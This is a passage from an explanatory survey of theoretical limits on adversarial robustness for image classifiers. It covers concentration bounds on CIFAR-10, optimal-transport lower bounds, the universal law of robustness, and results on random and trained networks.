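| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | Before expansion | After expansion | Equivalent Gaussian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
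| Best half-space | 5.2% | 6.3% | 0.09 |
| Errors inside hypercubes | 4.8% | 7.6% | 0.24 |
| Errors outside boxes | 5.9% | 18.1% | 0.65 |
| Most robust network on RobustBench | 6.4% | 24.7% | 0.84 |
| Madry's adversarially trained network | 12.7% | 53.0% | 1.21 |

By this measure, the errors of the best current network spread about nine times as fast as the best half-space does, so concentration would account for at most a ninth of the network's vulnerability.

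Part of the gap may come from how researchers measure robust accuracy. The estimates of h use the error-region definition, while benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition, which counts any departure from the original label as an error, even if the perturbation has changed what the picture shows. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people also misclassified many of the attacked images that its network got wrong. That network has 73.7% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its adversarial risk may be lower under the error-region definition.

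The half-spaces also limit the bounds that start from changes of prediction, such as the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. A classifier could split the CIFAR-10 photographs in half by a single colour value, as in the earlier cube example. If that value is roughly Gaussian, perturbations of up to 8/255 can change the prediction for only about 10% of the photographs. A theorem that uses only the distribution of the inputs and the fact that each of two labels covers half of them therefore cannot guarantee that perturbations of this size change the prediction for a larger share.

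### A classifier that nobody has learned

The adversarial risk of 6.3% is for a classifier that nobody has trained. Prescott and colleagues define this classifier as the true labelling with deliberate mistakes inside the half-space. Building it would require correctly labelling all the other photographs and their perturbed versions, which is the original problem. The search for the half-space does not use the photographs' labels.

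The estimates rule out one explanation, that the distribution of photographs forces every imperfect classifier to be fragile. They leave open whether an algorithm can learn, from a realistic amount of data, a classifier whose mistakes can't be reached by small changes to many other images. Prescott and colleagues don't settle this question, and Mahloujifar and colleagues warned that learning such a classifier might even be infeasible. Zhang and Evans consider the estimates too optimistic because the estimates ignore the labels and allow for classifiers that may not be learnable.

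### Larger images

All of these estimates are for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues noted in 2026 that earlier work had measured concentration only on low-resolution datasets and had not examined how it changes with resolution. They took their own measurements on images of up to 96 by 96 pixels, but these don't fill the gap because they estimated the volume of a box around each class rather than how fast the class's subsets grow.

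The memory needed for the half-space search is one obstacle. Its published form stores a covariance matrix with n² entries, which is nearly 23 billion for colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. Estimating reliable principal components would also require a great many images.

Even without a full search, simple sets give useful upper bounds on concentration for large images. One such set is the 5% of photographs with the highest value for one colour in one pixel. In ℓ∞, this set grows at the same rate however many other pixels there are. At 4/255, a common perturbation budget for ImageNet, it would grow to about 5.7% of photographs if the value were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.25, and to 6.6% if the value were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

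A fixed ℓ2 budget matters less at higher resolution. If brightness varies as much per pixel in 224 by 224 photographs as in CIFAR-10, it has a standard deviation of about 49 in ℓ2 distance. If brightness is also Gaussian, images within 0.5 of the brightest 5% would make up about 5.1% of the distribution, and images within 3 would make up 5.7%. Higher resolution therefore does not make photographs concentrated enough for these bounds to matter at the usual budgets.

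## What do limits based on inputs alone leave out?

The concentration estimates for CIFAR-10 depend only on the images, so they would stay the same if someone shuffled the labels. Zhang and Evans object that the concentration function allows any large enough set of inputs to be the error region, including sets that any sensible learner would classify correctly.

### Errors far from the boundary

Zhang and Evans illustrate this with two equally common, round Gaussian clusters. An input's true label depends on which side of the plane midway between the clusters it lies on. The half-space that grows most slowly in ℓ2 lies at the far end of one cluster.

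Suppose the clusters have standard deviation 1 and their centres are 6 apart, so each centre is 3 from the boundary. To be as robust as the limit allows at an error rate of 1%, a classifier would have to make all its mistakes in the half-space, which begins 5.05 from the boundary. All the inputs in and around the half-space have the same label, so even a nearest-neighbour classifier would get them right.

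A learner is more likely to err close to the boundary. If it places its own boundary 0.95 too far towards one cluster, its error rate is also 1%. With a budget of 1, this strip of errors grows to 8.4% of inputs, compared with 7.3% for the far half-space. In this example, the limit corresponds to an implausible error region but overstates the achievable robustness by only about one percentage point.

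### Label uncertainty

To exclude implausible error regions, Zhang and Evans use disagreements among people who label the same image. Suppose a share η_y of people give an image the label y, and its official label is c. Its label uncertainty is

1 − η_c + (the largest η_y among the other labels).

An image scores 0 if everyone gives it the official label. If 70% of people say "cat", the official label, and 30% say "dog", it scores 0.6. A score of 1 means another label is as popular as the official one, and a score of 2 means everyone agrees on a different label.

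The label uncertainty of a set is the average label uncertainty of its images. The new problem is to find the set E with the smallest P(E_ε) among sets with P(E) at least α and label uncertainty at least γ. By Theorem 4.2, one minus this minimum is the highest robustness of any classifier whose error region meets both conditions. The proof is the same as without labels. The label condition leaves fewer sets to choose from, so the limit on robustness can only fall or stay the same.

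The shares η_y come from CIFAR-10H, a collection of people's answers for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images have an uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% have an uncertainty above 0.7. Trained networks tend to err on the more ambiguous images. For the robust networks then on RobustBench, the misclassified images had an average uncertainty of 0.17 to 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for all test images. The images misclassified by more accurate networks were also more ambiguous.

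Zhang and Evans added the condition on label uncertainty, with γ = 0.17, to their search, which covered hypercubes for ℓ∞ and balls for ℓ2. The table shows the limits on robust accuracy for α = 5%.

| Budget on CIFAR-10 | Limit without labels | Limit with label uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
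| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

At the usual budgets of 8/255 and 0.5, taking labels into account lowers the limit by less than two percentage points. The effect is larger at a higher error rate. For classifiers with at least 8% error, the limit at 8/255 fell from 90% to about 82%. The best robust network of the time had about that error rate and a robust accuracy of 66%, about 16 points below the limit. Robust accuracy has since reached 75.3%, but at a lower error rate, where the limit is somewhat higher.

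The 82% is not a proven ceiling, because a better search could raise it, as half-spaces raised the earlier box-based limits.

The choice of γ is also partly circular because it is based on the mistakes of existing networks. The limit therefore applies only to classifiers whose mistakes are about as ambiguous as theirs, and a new training method could produce different mistakes. The condition is also loose because it applies only to the average score. For example, a set passes if 9% of its images score 1 and the rest score 0.09.

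Zhang and Evans suggest that uncertain inputs may explain the vulnerability of robust networks better than concentration does, but their own experiment points to a small effect. When they let a network with 59.5% robust accuracy abstain on the 2% of images with the highest uncertainty, its robust accuracy rose to 60.4%. Most of the excluded images were vulnerable, but they made up only about 4% of the network's failures under attack.

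### Pairing inputs from different classes

Other limits use the labels and need no assumption about the classifier's errors. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) derives the lowest error that any classifier can have under attack when there are two equally common classes. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gives a simpler proof. Both papers count an answer as wrong if it differs from the original input's label.

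If two inputs from different classes are at most 2ε apart, the adversary can move both to their midpoint, so every classifier is wrong about at least one of them. The more such pairs one can form, the more errors every classifier must make.

Consider all the ways of pairing the inputs of one class with those of the other, and let D_ε be the smallest possible share of pairs that are more than 2ε apart. Then

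lowest robust risk = ½ · (1 − D_ε).

D_ε is an optimal transport cost, the smallest amount of probability that must move farther than 2ε to turn one distribution into another. The pairing argument shows that no classifier can have a risk below the bound, and the theorem shows that the bound is exact.

For example, suppose every input of class A is the same point, half of class B lies 1.5ε away from it, and the other half lies 5ε away. Then half of the inputs in each class can be paired with inputs of the other class within 2ε, so D_ε is 1/2 and the lowest robust risk is 25%. A classifier achieves this by accepting errors on the nearer half of class B.

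For the two Gaussian clusters with centres 6 apart, the best pairing shifts each cluster towards the other by ε and matches the parts that then overlap. For ε below 3, the lowest robust risk is Φ(−(3 − ε)), which is 2.3% for ε = 1 and 16% for ε = 2. It reaches 50% at ε = 3. The flat boundary midway between the clusters achieves this lowest risk, so a more complicated classifier could not be more robust.

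Bhagoji and colleagues also solved the Gaussian case for ℓ∞. Suppose the two centres are μ and −μ. The adversary can shrink every coordinate of μ by up to ε, which reduces those smaller than ε to zero. If μ has 100 coordinates of 0.3, the centres are again 6 apart. A budget of 0.1 shrinks each coordinate to 0.2 and raises the lowest possible error from 0.13% to 2.3%. If the classes differ in only one coordinate, the same budget raises it only to 0.19%. The best robust classifier ignores coordinates that the adversary can reduce to zero, which makes it less accurate on unperturbed inputs.

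### Irreducible label error

At ε = 0, where there is no adversary, the transport formula gives the lowest error any classifier can achieve. Some error is unavoidable because the same input can belong to either class. For the two Gaussian clusters, the lowest error is 0.13%.

Mistakes in labelling add to the minimum. Suppose each label is wrong with a probability q below 1/2, independently of the image. Suppose also that a share v of inputs lies within ε of a point to which the classifier gives a different label. For these inputs, the adversary can always produce an answer that differs from the recorded label, whatever that label is. For the rest, the classifier disagrees with the recorded label at least a fraction q of the time. The robust risk is therefore at least

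v + q(1 − v).

The isoperimetric bounds on changes of prediction can provide a value for v. For q = 2% and v = 10%, the minimum is 11.8%. Random label errors of this kind therefore raise the bound by at most q. They cannot explain a large gap between accuracy with and without an attack, because they lower both accuracies.

### Where the transport limits become uninformative

To estimate D_ε for photographs, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes and used a matching algorithm to pair as many as possible across the classes at a distance of at most 2ε. For ℓ∞ perturbations of CIFAR-10, the lowest possible error stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. Pydi and Jog used a different pair of classes and also found a minimum of zero at 40/255. For ℓ2, the minimum was still zero at a budget of 3, although adversarial training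 stopped converging at 1.5 in Bhagoji and colleagues' experiments.

A minimum of zero on a sample, like the distances between sampled images, is weak evidence about new images. Dohmatob (2020) notes in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* that the number of samples needed for a good estimate grows exponentially with the dimension.

Pydi and Jog obtained a higher limit by replacing each training image with a Gaussian cloud. They report that no algorithm can have less than 25% error on this version of CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, if the standard deviation of the noise is half the average distance between images of the two classes. But CIFAR-10 images are roughly 20 apart, so the noise in each colour value would have a standard deviation of about 10, or ten times the full brightness range. The same method gives a minimum error of about 16% without an adversary.

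Simpler formulas avoid the matching but lose most of the information. Pydi and Jog show that the lowest robust risk is at least ½ · (1 − W₁/(2ε)), where W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance between the classes. For the Gaussian clusters, W₁ is 6, so this bound is not positive until ε exceeds 3, and by then the exact formula already gives 50%. Dohmatob uses ε in place of 2ε, so that bound is not positive until ε exceeds 6.

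### How many examples does robust learning need?

Even if a robust classifier exists, an algorithm still has to find it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why known methods fail:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. Finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

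Ludwig Schmidt and his co-authors showed in 2018 that robustness can require more data than accuracy does. They studied two Gaussian classes with opposite means. One example is enough to learn a fairly accurate classifier, but to resist ℓ∞ perturbations of a fixed size, a learner needs a number of examples roughly proportional to √n, where n is the dimension.

Bhagoji and colleagues worked out the lowest possible error in this problem for any number of examples. The table applies their approach to 10,000 dimensions. In each dimension, the mean of one class is a random number with standard deviation 1, the mean of the other class is its negative, and the noise has standard deviation 10. The adversary may change every coordinate by 0.5.

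| Training examples | Lowest error without an adversary | Lowest error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.13% | 30% |
| 30 | below 0.001% | 4% |
| 100 | practically zero | 0.01% |

A classifier that knows the true means makes almost no errors under attack, so the only obstacle here is a lack of data. After ten examples, the learner's estimates of the means are still small, with about 90% of them below 0.5. Together, these weak signals give high accuracy, but the adversary can remove them all.

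Bubeck and colleagues argue that a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main problem. Suppose the learner has a list of N candidate classifiers, and for every version of the task that it might face, the list contains one with a robust risk of at most δ. The learner can test every candidate under attack on the training data and keep the best. To find one with a robust risk of at most δ + δ′, it needs a number of examples of the order of

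(δ + δ′)/δ′² · log N.

Because of the logarithm, even a list that grows exponentially with the dimension requires only a moderate number of examples. Bubeck and colleagues extend the result to classes from smooth generators, where the number of parameters roughly replaces log N.

For photographs, this may still be a lot of data. If the generators have ten million parameters, the guarantee requires at least on the order of ten million examples, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a shortage of data on that dataset. Testing every candidate would also take exponential time.

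### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn then constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle. The inputs look like standard Gaussian vectors except within a hidden subspace, where the two classes are well separated. Even there, each class matches a Gaussian in many of its moments (averages of powers and products of the coordinates), so simple statistics don't reveal the subspace. Someone who knows the subspace can classify the inputs robustly. A linear rule that is easy to learn also separates the classes, but small perturbations can fool it.

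Their theorem covers algorithms in the statistical query model, which learn only from approximate averages over the data. Many common methods, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent, fit this model. To learn a classifier that resists even small perturbations, such an algorithm needs a number of queries that grows exponentially with the dimension, even if each average has only an exponentially small error. With unlimited computation, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn a classifier that resists much larger perturbations.

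This theorem relies on no unproved conjecture, so a faster algorithm for some other problem cannot refute it. But it doesn't cover methods that examine individual examples, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. In 2018, Bubeck and colleagues wrote that the only known problems that were exponentially hard for statistical-query algorithms but fast to solve by other methods involved linear equations over finite fields. Researchers have since found fast lattice-based algorithms for some nearly noiseless problems with a hidden direction. A problem's hardness for statistical-query algorithms is therefore weaker evidence that it is hard in general than it seemed in 2018.

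In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) replaced the restriction to statistical queries with a standard cryptographic assumption about pseudorandom generators. A pseudorandom generator is a fast procedure that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no efficient algorithm can tell from a truly random one. In their task, there is a classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs themselves, but learning a robust classifier is computationally hard.

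Nobody has proved that secure pseudorandom generators exist. They cannot exist if P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Whether P = NP is still an open question in late 2026. A faster-than-expected algorithm for such problems would not rule out secure generators if it still took more than polynomial time, though a particular generator could turn out to be insecure.

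Both tasks are artificial, and neither theorem shows that the structure of photographs is hidden in a similar way. Progress since 2018 suggests that at least part of the problem was a lack of good methods, data or computing power. Bubeck and colleagues noted that year that the best defence had less than 50% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and today's best defence does much better.

Computational hardness can also protect a classifier, because adversarial examples may exist that an adversary cannot find. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) starts from any task in which a classifier has a small error rate α, but an adversary with unlimited computation can fool it on a much larger share β of inputs by changing a few coordinates. It then constructs a related task and classifier for which efficient adversaries succeed on at most a share α of inputs, while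 unlimited ones still succeed on about β.

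## Can isoperimetry limit networks of a given size or architecture?

The bounds so far apply to any classifier, and for small photographs they allow far more robustness than trained networks achieve. But a network with a limited number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) can represent only some classifiers, so a stricter limit may apply to it. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved such a limit in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, using isoperimetry to bound how much a smooth function can vary across the data.

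### The universal law of robustness

The law applies to functions f that output a number rather than a label and are fitted to training labels y between −1 and 1. It measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant L of f. If f outputs −1 at one input and 1 at another, the two inputs are at least 2/L apart, so when L is small, only a large perturbation can change the output from −1 to 1.

Let N be the number of training examples, n the input dimension and p the number of parameters. The theorem has four main assumptions:

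1. The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: any function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2 · exp(−nt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant. Gaussian vectors with an average length of about 1 satisfy this with c = 1. The inputs may also come from a mixture of such distributions if N is large enough for the number of components.
2. The labels are noisy. Their variance for a given input, averaged over inputs, is σ² > 0.
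3. The parameters enter smoothly. Changing them by a distance t changes no output by more than Jt.
4. The parameters are bounded, so that no two settings are more than W apart.

A function that outputs the correct average label for every input has a mean squared error of about σ² on the training examples. To reach σ² − ε, a function has to fit some of the noise as well. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class that does this satisfies

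L ≥ C · (ε/σ) · √(Nn / (c · (p · log(1 + 60WJ/ε) + log(4/δ)))),

where C is a universal constant. The theorem also requires n to be large compared with cL²σ²/ε², but a slightly weaker version doesn't need this.

Up to constants and logarithmic factors, L is at least √(Nn/p). (The usual notation is √(nd/p), with n for the number of examples and d for the dimension.) For CIFAR-10 (N = 50,000 and n = 3,072), this gives an L of at least 55 for a network with one parameter per image, and at least 4 for one with ten million parameters. An L of about 1 requires 154 million parameters, or n per image.

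### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The idea of the proof is easiest to see when the labels are coin flips and f must match them all exactly.

1. Choose one function f before drawing any data. The inputs where f is 1 are at least 2/L from those where f is −1. For Gaussian inputs of length about 1, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least one of these two sets has probability at most Φ(−√n/L). For n = 3,072 and L = 5, this is less than 10⁻²⁷.
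2. About half of the examples carry the label of the rarer set, and each of their inputs would have to fall in that set. The probability of this is roughly exp(−Nn/L²), ignoring constants in the exponent.
3. In a class of M functions, the probability that any of them fits is at most M · exp(−Nn/L²). This is tiny unless log M is at least about Nn/L².
4. A class with p parameters is infinite, but a fine grid of parameter settings approximates every function in it. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about p times a logarithmic factor. Setting Nn/L² equal to p gives L = √(Nn/p).

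For functions that fit only part of the noise, Bubeck and Sellke use the correlation between the function's values and the noise. Let zᵢ be the noise in the i-th label. With high probability, a function with error below σ² − ε has an average f(xᵢ)zᵢ of at least ε/4. A smooth function chosen in advance hardly varies across the inputs, so these products nearly cancel.

The fourth step is why the parameters must be bounded. A single unbounded parameter could index every function in a long list of smooth functions, and the grid would then be enormous. Bubeck and Sellke also construct three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. Compressing a large network into a small one doesn't avoid the law, because if only s of the p parameters are nonzero, the limit depends on roughly s · log p instead of p.

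The rate √(Nn/p) is essentially the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are almost certainly more than 1 apart, so a function can have a separate smooth bump of the right height at each training input. Such a function has N(n + 1) parameters and an L that doesn't grow with N or n. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first gives functions with fewer parameters and a larger L, which is still close to √(Nn/p).

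The proven constants make the law's bound much weaker than its rate suggests. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit but unoptimized constants. For p = N, random labels and n = 3,072, they imply only that L is at least about 0.055. But two random inputs of length 1 are about 1.41 apart, and labels of −1 and 1 differ by 2, so an exact fit already requires an L of at least about 1.41. With these constants and p = N, the law improves on that simple bound only when n is above about two million.

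### The law is about memorizing noise

The bump function fits the training labels but outputs zero for almost every new input. Any function with a small L is also nearly constant on new inputs from a single isoperimetric distribution in high dimensions, because its outputs have a standard deviation of at most about L√(c/n). To output −1 for half of these inputs and 1 for the other half, a function needs an L of about √n, however many parameters it has. When p is at least N, the universal law's lower bound on L is no higher than this.

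The law is therefore more informative about mixtures. Suppose cats and dogs form two isoperimetric distributions some distance apart, and 2% of the training labels are wrong. A function with few parameters and a small L could separate the cats from the dogs. A function needs a large L or about Nn parameters only if it also reproduces the wrong labels. The noise here is weak (σ = 0.28), and because ε is at most σ², the factor ε/σ is at most 0.28.

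Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law. Leslie Rice and co-authors had found in 2020 that stopping early improves robustness.

### Estimates for MNIST and ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments by Aleksander Madry and co-authors on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks under attack rose from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters, and reached about 95% at around three million.

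With n = 784, the law requires 47 million parameters. But handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, so Bubeck and Sellke replaced n with an effective dimension. Values between 15 and 150 give roughly one to ten million parameters, which overlaps the upper part of the experimental range. The classical rule of one parameter per example gives only 60,000.

For ImageNet, they used 14 million images and an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 input values. This gives an estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters for a robust model, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet because networks were too small.

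This prediction depends heavily on the effective dimension. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a study that estimated it at about 40 for ImageNet. At that value, the law requires about 560 million parameters, which networks of the time already had. They justify a larger estimate by noting that scale matters too, because a sphere of radius r < 1 behaves as if its dimension were larger by a factor of 1/r². But nobody has measured this scale for photographs, so the estimate could be wrong by a factor of 100.

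They call the comparison highly speculative and list other gaps. The experiments measured accuracy on attacked test images, whereas the law relates training error to L. The attacks were in ℓ∞, but the law is for ℓ2. It is also unclear what counts as noise in a dataset with few wrong labels. They used the error rate of good ordinary models, a few percent on MNIST, as the noise level.

### Without isoperimetry

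The law depends on n only through the ratio n/c, which seems to be small for CIFAR-10. Isoperimetry limits how much any smooth function of an image can vary, and brightness is one such function. If one rescales the photographs to lie at a distance of about 1 from their average, the standard deviation of brightness is about 0.5. If brightness is roughly Gaussian, n/c is then at most about 4, and the law requires at most about 200,000 parameters instead of 154 million.

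Treating the photographs as a mixture, for example of dark and bright ones, could raise the ratio. But with Bubeck and Sellke's constants, 50,000 examples are too few for even two components, though sharper constants would allow more components.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, dropped the isoperimetry assumption. They proved that, for any distribution of inputs with length at most 1, a function that fits below the noise level has a Lipschitz constant L of at least about ε√(N/p). The dimension no longer appears in the bound because, without isoperimetry, they can only use the fact that the function varies by at most 2L over a ball of radius 1. Under their law, a small L requires only about N parameters. They consider this consistent with reports that networks with a million parameters can fit CIFAR-10 robustly.

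They also proved that L is at least of the order of εN^(1/n) for functions with any number of parameters. L must therefore eventually rise as the number of examples N grows, because the examples crowd together. But this requires N to be exponential in the dimension n. For CIFAR-10, N^(1/n) is 1.004.

Peter's extensions keep the original rate under weaker assumptions. The inputs may come from a Markov chain, where each input depends on the previous one. They may also have heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, but the proof then works only for up to about 16 parameters per example. It therefore cannot show that a small L requires n parameters per example when n is in the thousands.

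### Steep functions that are safe at typical inputs

A single steep spot can make a function's Lipschitz constant large. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even though its average squared slope is exponentially small. Such a function has a large Lipschitz constant but is almost flat at typical inputs, so small perturbations there hardly change its output. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, therefore argue that large Lipschitz constants cannot by themselves explain why adversarial examples are so common and easy to find.

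For a classifier, L can also be arbitrary. A network typically computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. Dividing all scores by 1,000 makes L a thousand times smaller without changing any answer. von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoid both problems by replacing L with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. For isoperimetric data, they show that a classifier from a finite class of M classifiers, with log M at least N, can fit noisy labels only if this distance is at most of the order of

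√(log M/(Nn)),

apart from a term of order 1/√n. Since log M roughly corresponds to the number of parameters, an average distance that doesn't shrink with n again requires about Nn of them.

For many classifiers, the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues already gives a stricter limit. If a classifier splits a Gaussian distribution evenly between two labels, and the vectors have length about 1, the average distance is at most 0.8/√n, whatever the size of the network. With a single source of data, the new law therefore matters mainly for classifiers that give almost all new inputs the same label. It could matter more for mixtures, and von Berg and colleagues say their framework extends to these.

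A network that meets the law's minimum size can still be fragile, because training may still produce a fragile function. Peter cites a 2023 result by Simone Bombari and co-authors on two simplified kinds of trained network. Random-features models, in which training adjusts only the last layer, remained fragile at every size. In neural tangent kernel models, which approximate a network by a linear function of its weights, certain activation functions gave robustness close to the law's limit once p was about Nn.

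### The two-layer conjecture

The universal law grew out of a conjecture in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj, 2020). A two-layer network with k neurons computes k weighted sums of the input, applies an activation function to each, and takes a weighted sum of the results. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Under the conjecture, for random inputs on a sphere and random labels of −1 or 1, every such network that fits the data has an L of at least a constant times √(N/k).

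Such a network has about kn parameters, so this matches √(Nn/p). It can fit N random labels with only about N/n neurons, or 16 for a dataset with the size and input dimension of CIFAR-10, but L is then at least about √n. Keeping L small requires about one neuron per example.

Unlike the universal law, the conjecture allows weights of any size. Wu and colleagues say they confirm it for bounded weights, but they state their bound in terms of parameters instead of neurons, which makes it weaker by a factor of about √n.

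Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture for ReLU and all other continuous piecewise-linear activations, up to one logarithmic factor. The usual grid of parameters fails because the weights are unbounded, so Shmalo instead counts the functions that the networks compute. Each ReLU neuron puts a crease in the function along a hyperplane. In three or more dimensions, creases on different hyperplanes can't cancel everywhere, so each remains in the network's function. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a crease. Shmalo can therefore rewrite even a network with enormous weights so that its coefficients are bounded in terms of L, and then use a grid of those coefficients.

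| Two-layer networks | Status of the √(N/k) limit in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bounded weights, any Lipschitz activation | Proved up to logarithmic factors |
| Any weights, piecewise-linear activation | Proved up to one logarithmic factor |
| Any weights, any Lipschitz activation, one neuron | Proved |
| Any weights, other activations, several neurons | Proved only for some combinations of N, n and k |
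| Any weights, no logarithmic factor | Open for most widths |

Shmalo also constructs a ReLU network with 2N neurons that fits any labels between −1 and 1 with an L below 5, if the inputs are nearly perpendicular. The limit is therefore tight at that width, apart from the logarithm. Whether networks with far fewer neurons can achieve an L close to √(N/k) is still open.

### Random networks

Another way to narrow the question is to fix the architecture and draw the weights at random, as programmers do before training. Amit Daniely and Hadas Shacham showed in 2020 that such networks have adversarial examples if their depth is fixed and each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett and colleagues extended this to ReLU networks of fixed depth whose layer widths may differ greatly, but not exponentially.

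Their proofs build on the case of a random linear function f(x) = w · x. A random direction w is nearly perpendicular to any given input x, so the output is typically only about ‖w‖‖x‖/√n. A step of length ‖x‖/√n along or against w is enough to reverse its sign. In 3,072 dimensions, that step is 1.8% of the length of x. Bartlett and colleagues prove that a random ReLU network is almost linear in a fairly large region around x, so one step along its gradient reverses the sign there too. But if the depth grows fast enough with n, a random network can be nearly constant, and adversarial examples disappear.

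### Rotations and convolutional networks

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) gives a shorter proof that covers convolutional networks and uses isoperimetry directly. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the input. If the input has m positions with r numbers, or channels, at each, it can be written as an r × m matrix X. Multiplying X by an r × r rotation matrix U rotates all its columns together.

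The simplest version assumes that r is even and that all activations are odd, meaning that negating the input negates the output. The first layer must have random weights whose distribution doesn't change under rotation, such as independent Gaussian weights. The later layers can be anything independent of the first.

1. Rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the weights of the first layer, which leaves their distribution unchanged. So instead of a fixed input and a random network, one can study a fixed network and a randomly rotated input.
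2. Because r is even, reversing the sign of every entry of X is a rotation. It also reverses the sign of the output. At least half of all rotations therefore give an output of zero or more, and at least half give zero or less.
3. The rotations themselves form a space with concentration of measure. If a set A contains a share μ of them, all but a share exp(−(r − 2)s²μ²/8) lie within distance s of A. Here the distance between two matrices is the ℓ2 norm of the differences between their entries.
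4. Changing the rotation by a distance s moves the input by at most s‖X‖_sp, where ‖X‖_sp is the largest factor by which the matrix X stretches a vector.

Applying the third step to both halves, with μ = 1/2 and s = τ/√(r − 2), shows that with probability at least 1 − 2 · exp(−τ²/32), either the output at X is exactly zero or some input within

τ‖X‖_sp/√(r − 2)

gives an output with a different sign.

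For 95% probability, τ is about 10.9. In a fully connected network, all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image count as channels at a single position, and the perturbation is at most 20% of the image's length. The rotated inputs then fill a sphere, and the sharper inequality for spheres lowers this bound to 3.5%.

If the first layer is convolutional, the number of channels matters more than the number of pixels. Colour photographs have only three channels. Even if the theorem allowed an odd number of channels, its bound for these photographs would be more than six times the image's norm, whereas reversing the sign of every value takes a step of only twice the norm. The theorem is therefore informative only for inputs with many channels.

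Daniely also covers ReLU networks of fixed depth. ReLU is not odd, so the second step fails. The proof instead assumes random Gaussian weights in every layer to ensure that both signs are common enough. Unlike the earlier proofs, this approach gives no method for finding the perturbation.

### From random weights to trained ones

These results show that many architectures are vulnerable before training, so training need not be the cause. But a random network has not learned a task, so a change in the sign of its output is not an error. The proofs also require the weights to be independent of the input. Training makes the weights depend on the data, and the network's output may then differ greatly between a photograph and a rotated copy. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

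However, some randomness can survive training. Odelia Melamed and co-authors proved in 2023 that two-layer ReLU networks remain vulnerable after ordinary training if the data lie in a low-dimensional flat subspace. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting values, and a small perturbation in those directions can change the network's answer. Starting with smaller weights, or penalizing large weights during training, reduces this vulnerability.

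CIFAR-10 photographs do not lie in such a subspace, but only 100 of the 3,072 dimensions contain about nine-tenths of their variance. Training probably changes the weights much less in the remaining directions, so a weaker form of the same effect may occur there.

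## Do trained networks behave as the bounds suggest?

If the geometry of high-dimensional space were the main cause of adversarial examples, networks should become more vulnerable to them as images gain pixels, and robust accuracy should plateau at a level that no training method can exceed. Researchers have tested both predictions, but the results could reflect a geometric limit, ambiguous labels, or the way networks learn.

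### Digits with more pixels

Shafahi and colleagues varied the number of pixels in MNIST images without changing their content, by replacing each pixel with a b × b square of identical pixels. A 28 × 28 image becomes 56 × 56 for b = 2 and 112 × 112 for b = 4. The enlarged images have up to 16 times as many dimensions, but they still vary in at most 784 directions. Enlargement multiplies the ℓ2 distance between any two images by b.

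Their Theorem 5 shows that the limit on robustness scales in the same way. If every classifier of the original digits is vulnerable on a share p of a class at an ℓ2 budget of ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits is vulnerable on the same share at bε, and vice versa. Two constructions explain why:

- A classifier for enlarged digits can also label the originals, by copying the pixels first. Copying turns a perturbation of length ε into one of length bε.
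- A classifier for the originals can also label enlarged digits, by averaging each square first. Averaging divides the length of a perturbation by at least b.

The natural ℓ2 budget therefore grows with the square root of the number of pixels. A budget of 1.5 for the original digits corresponds to 6 for the 112 × 112 version. An ℓ∞ budget needs no adjustment, because neither copying nor averaging increases the largest change to a single pixel.

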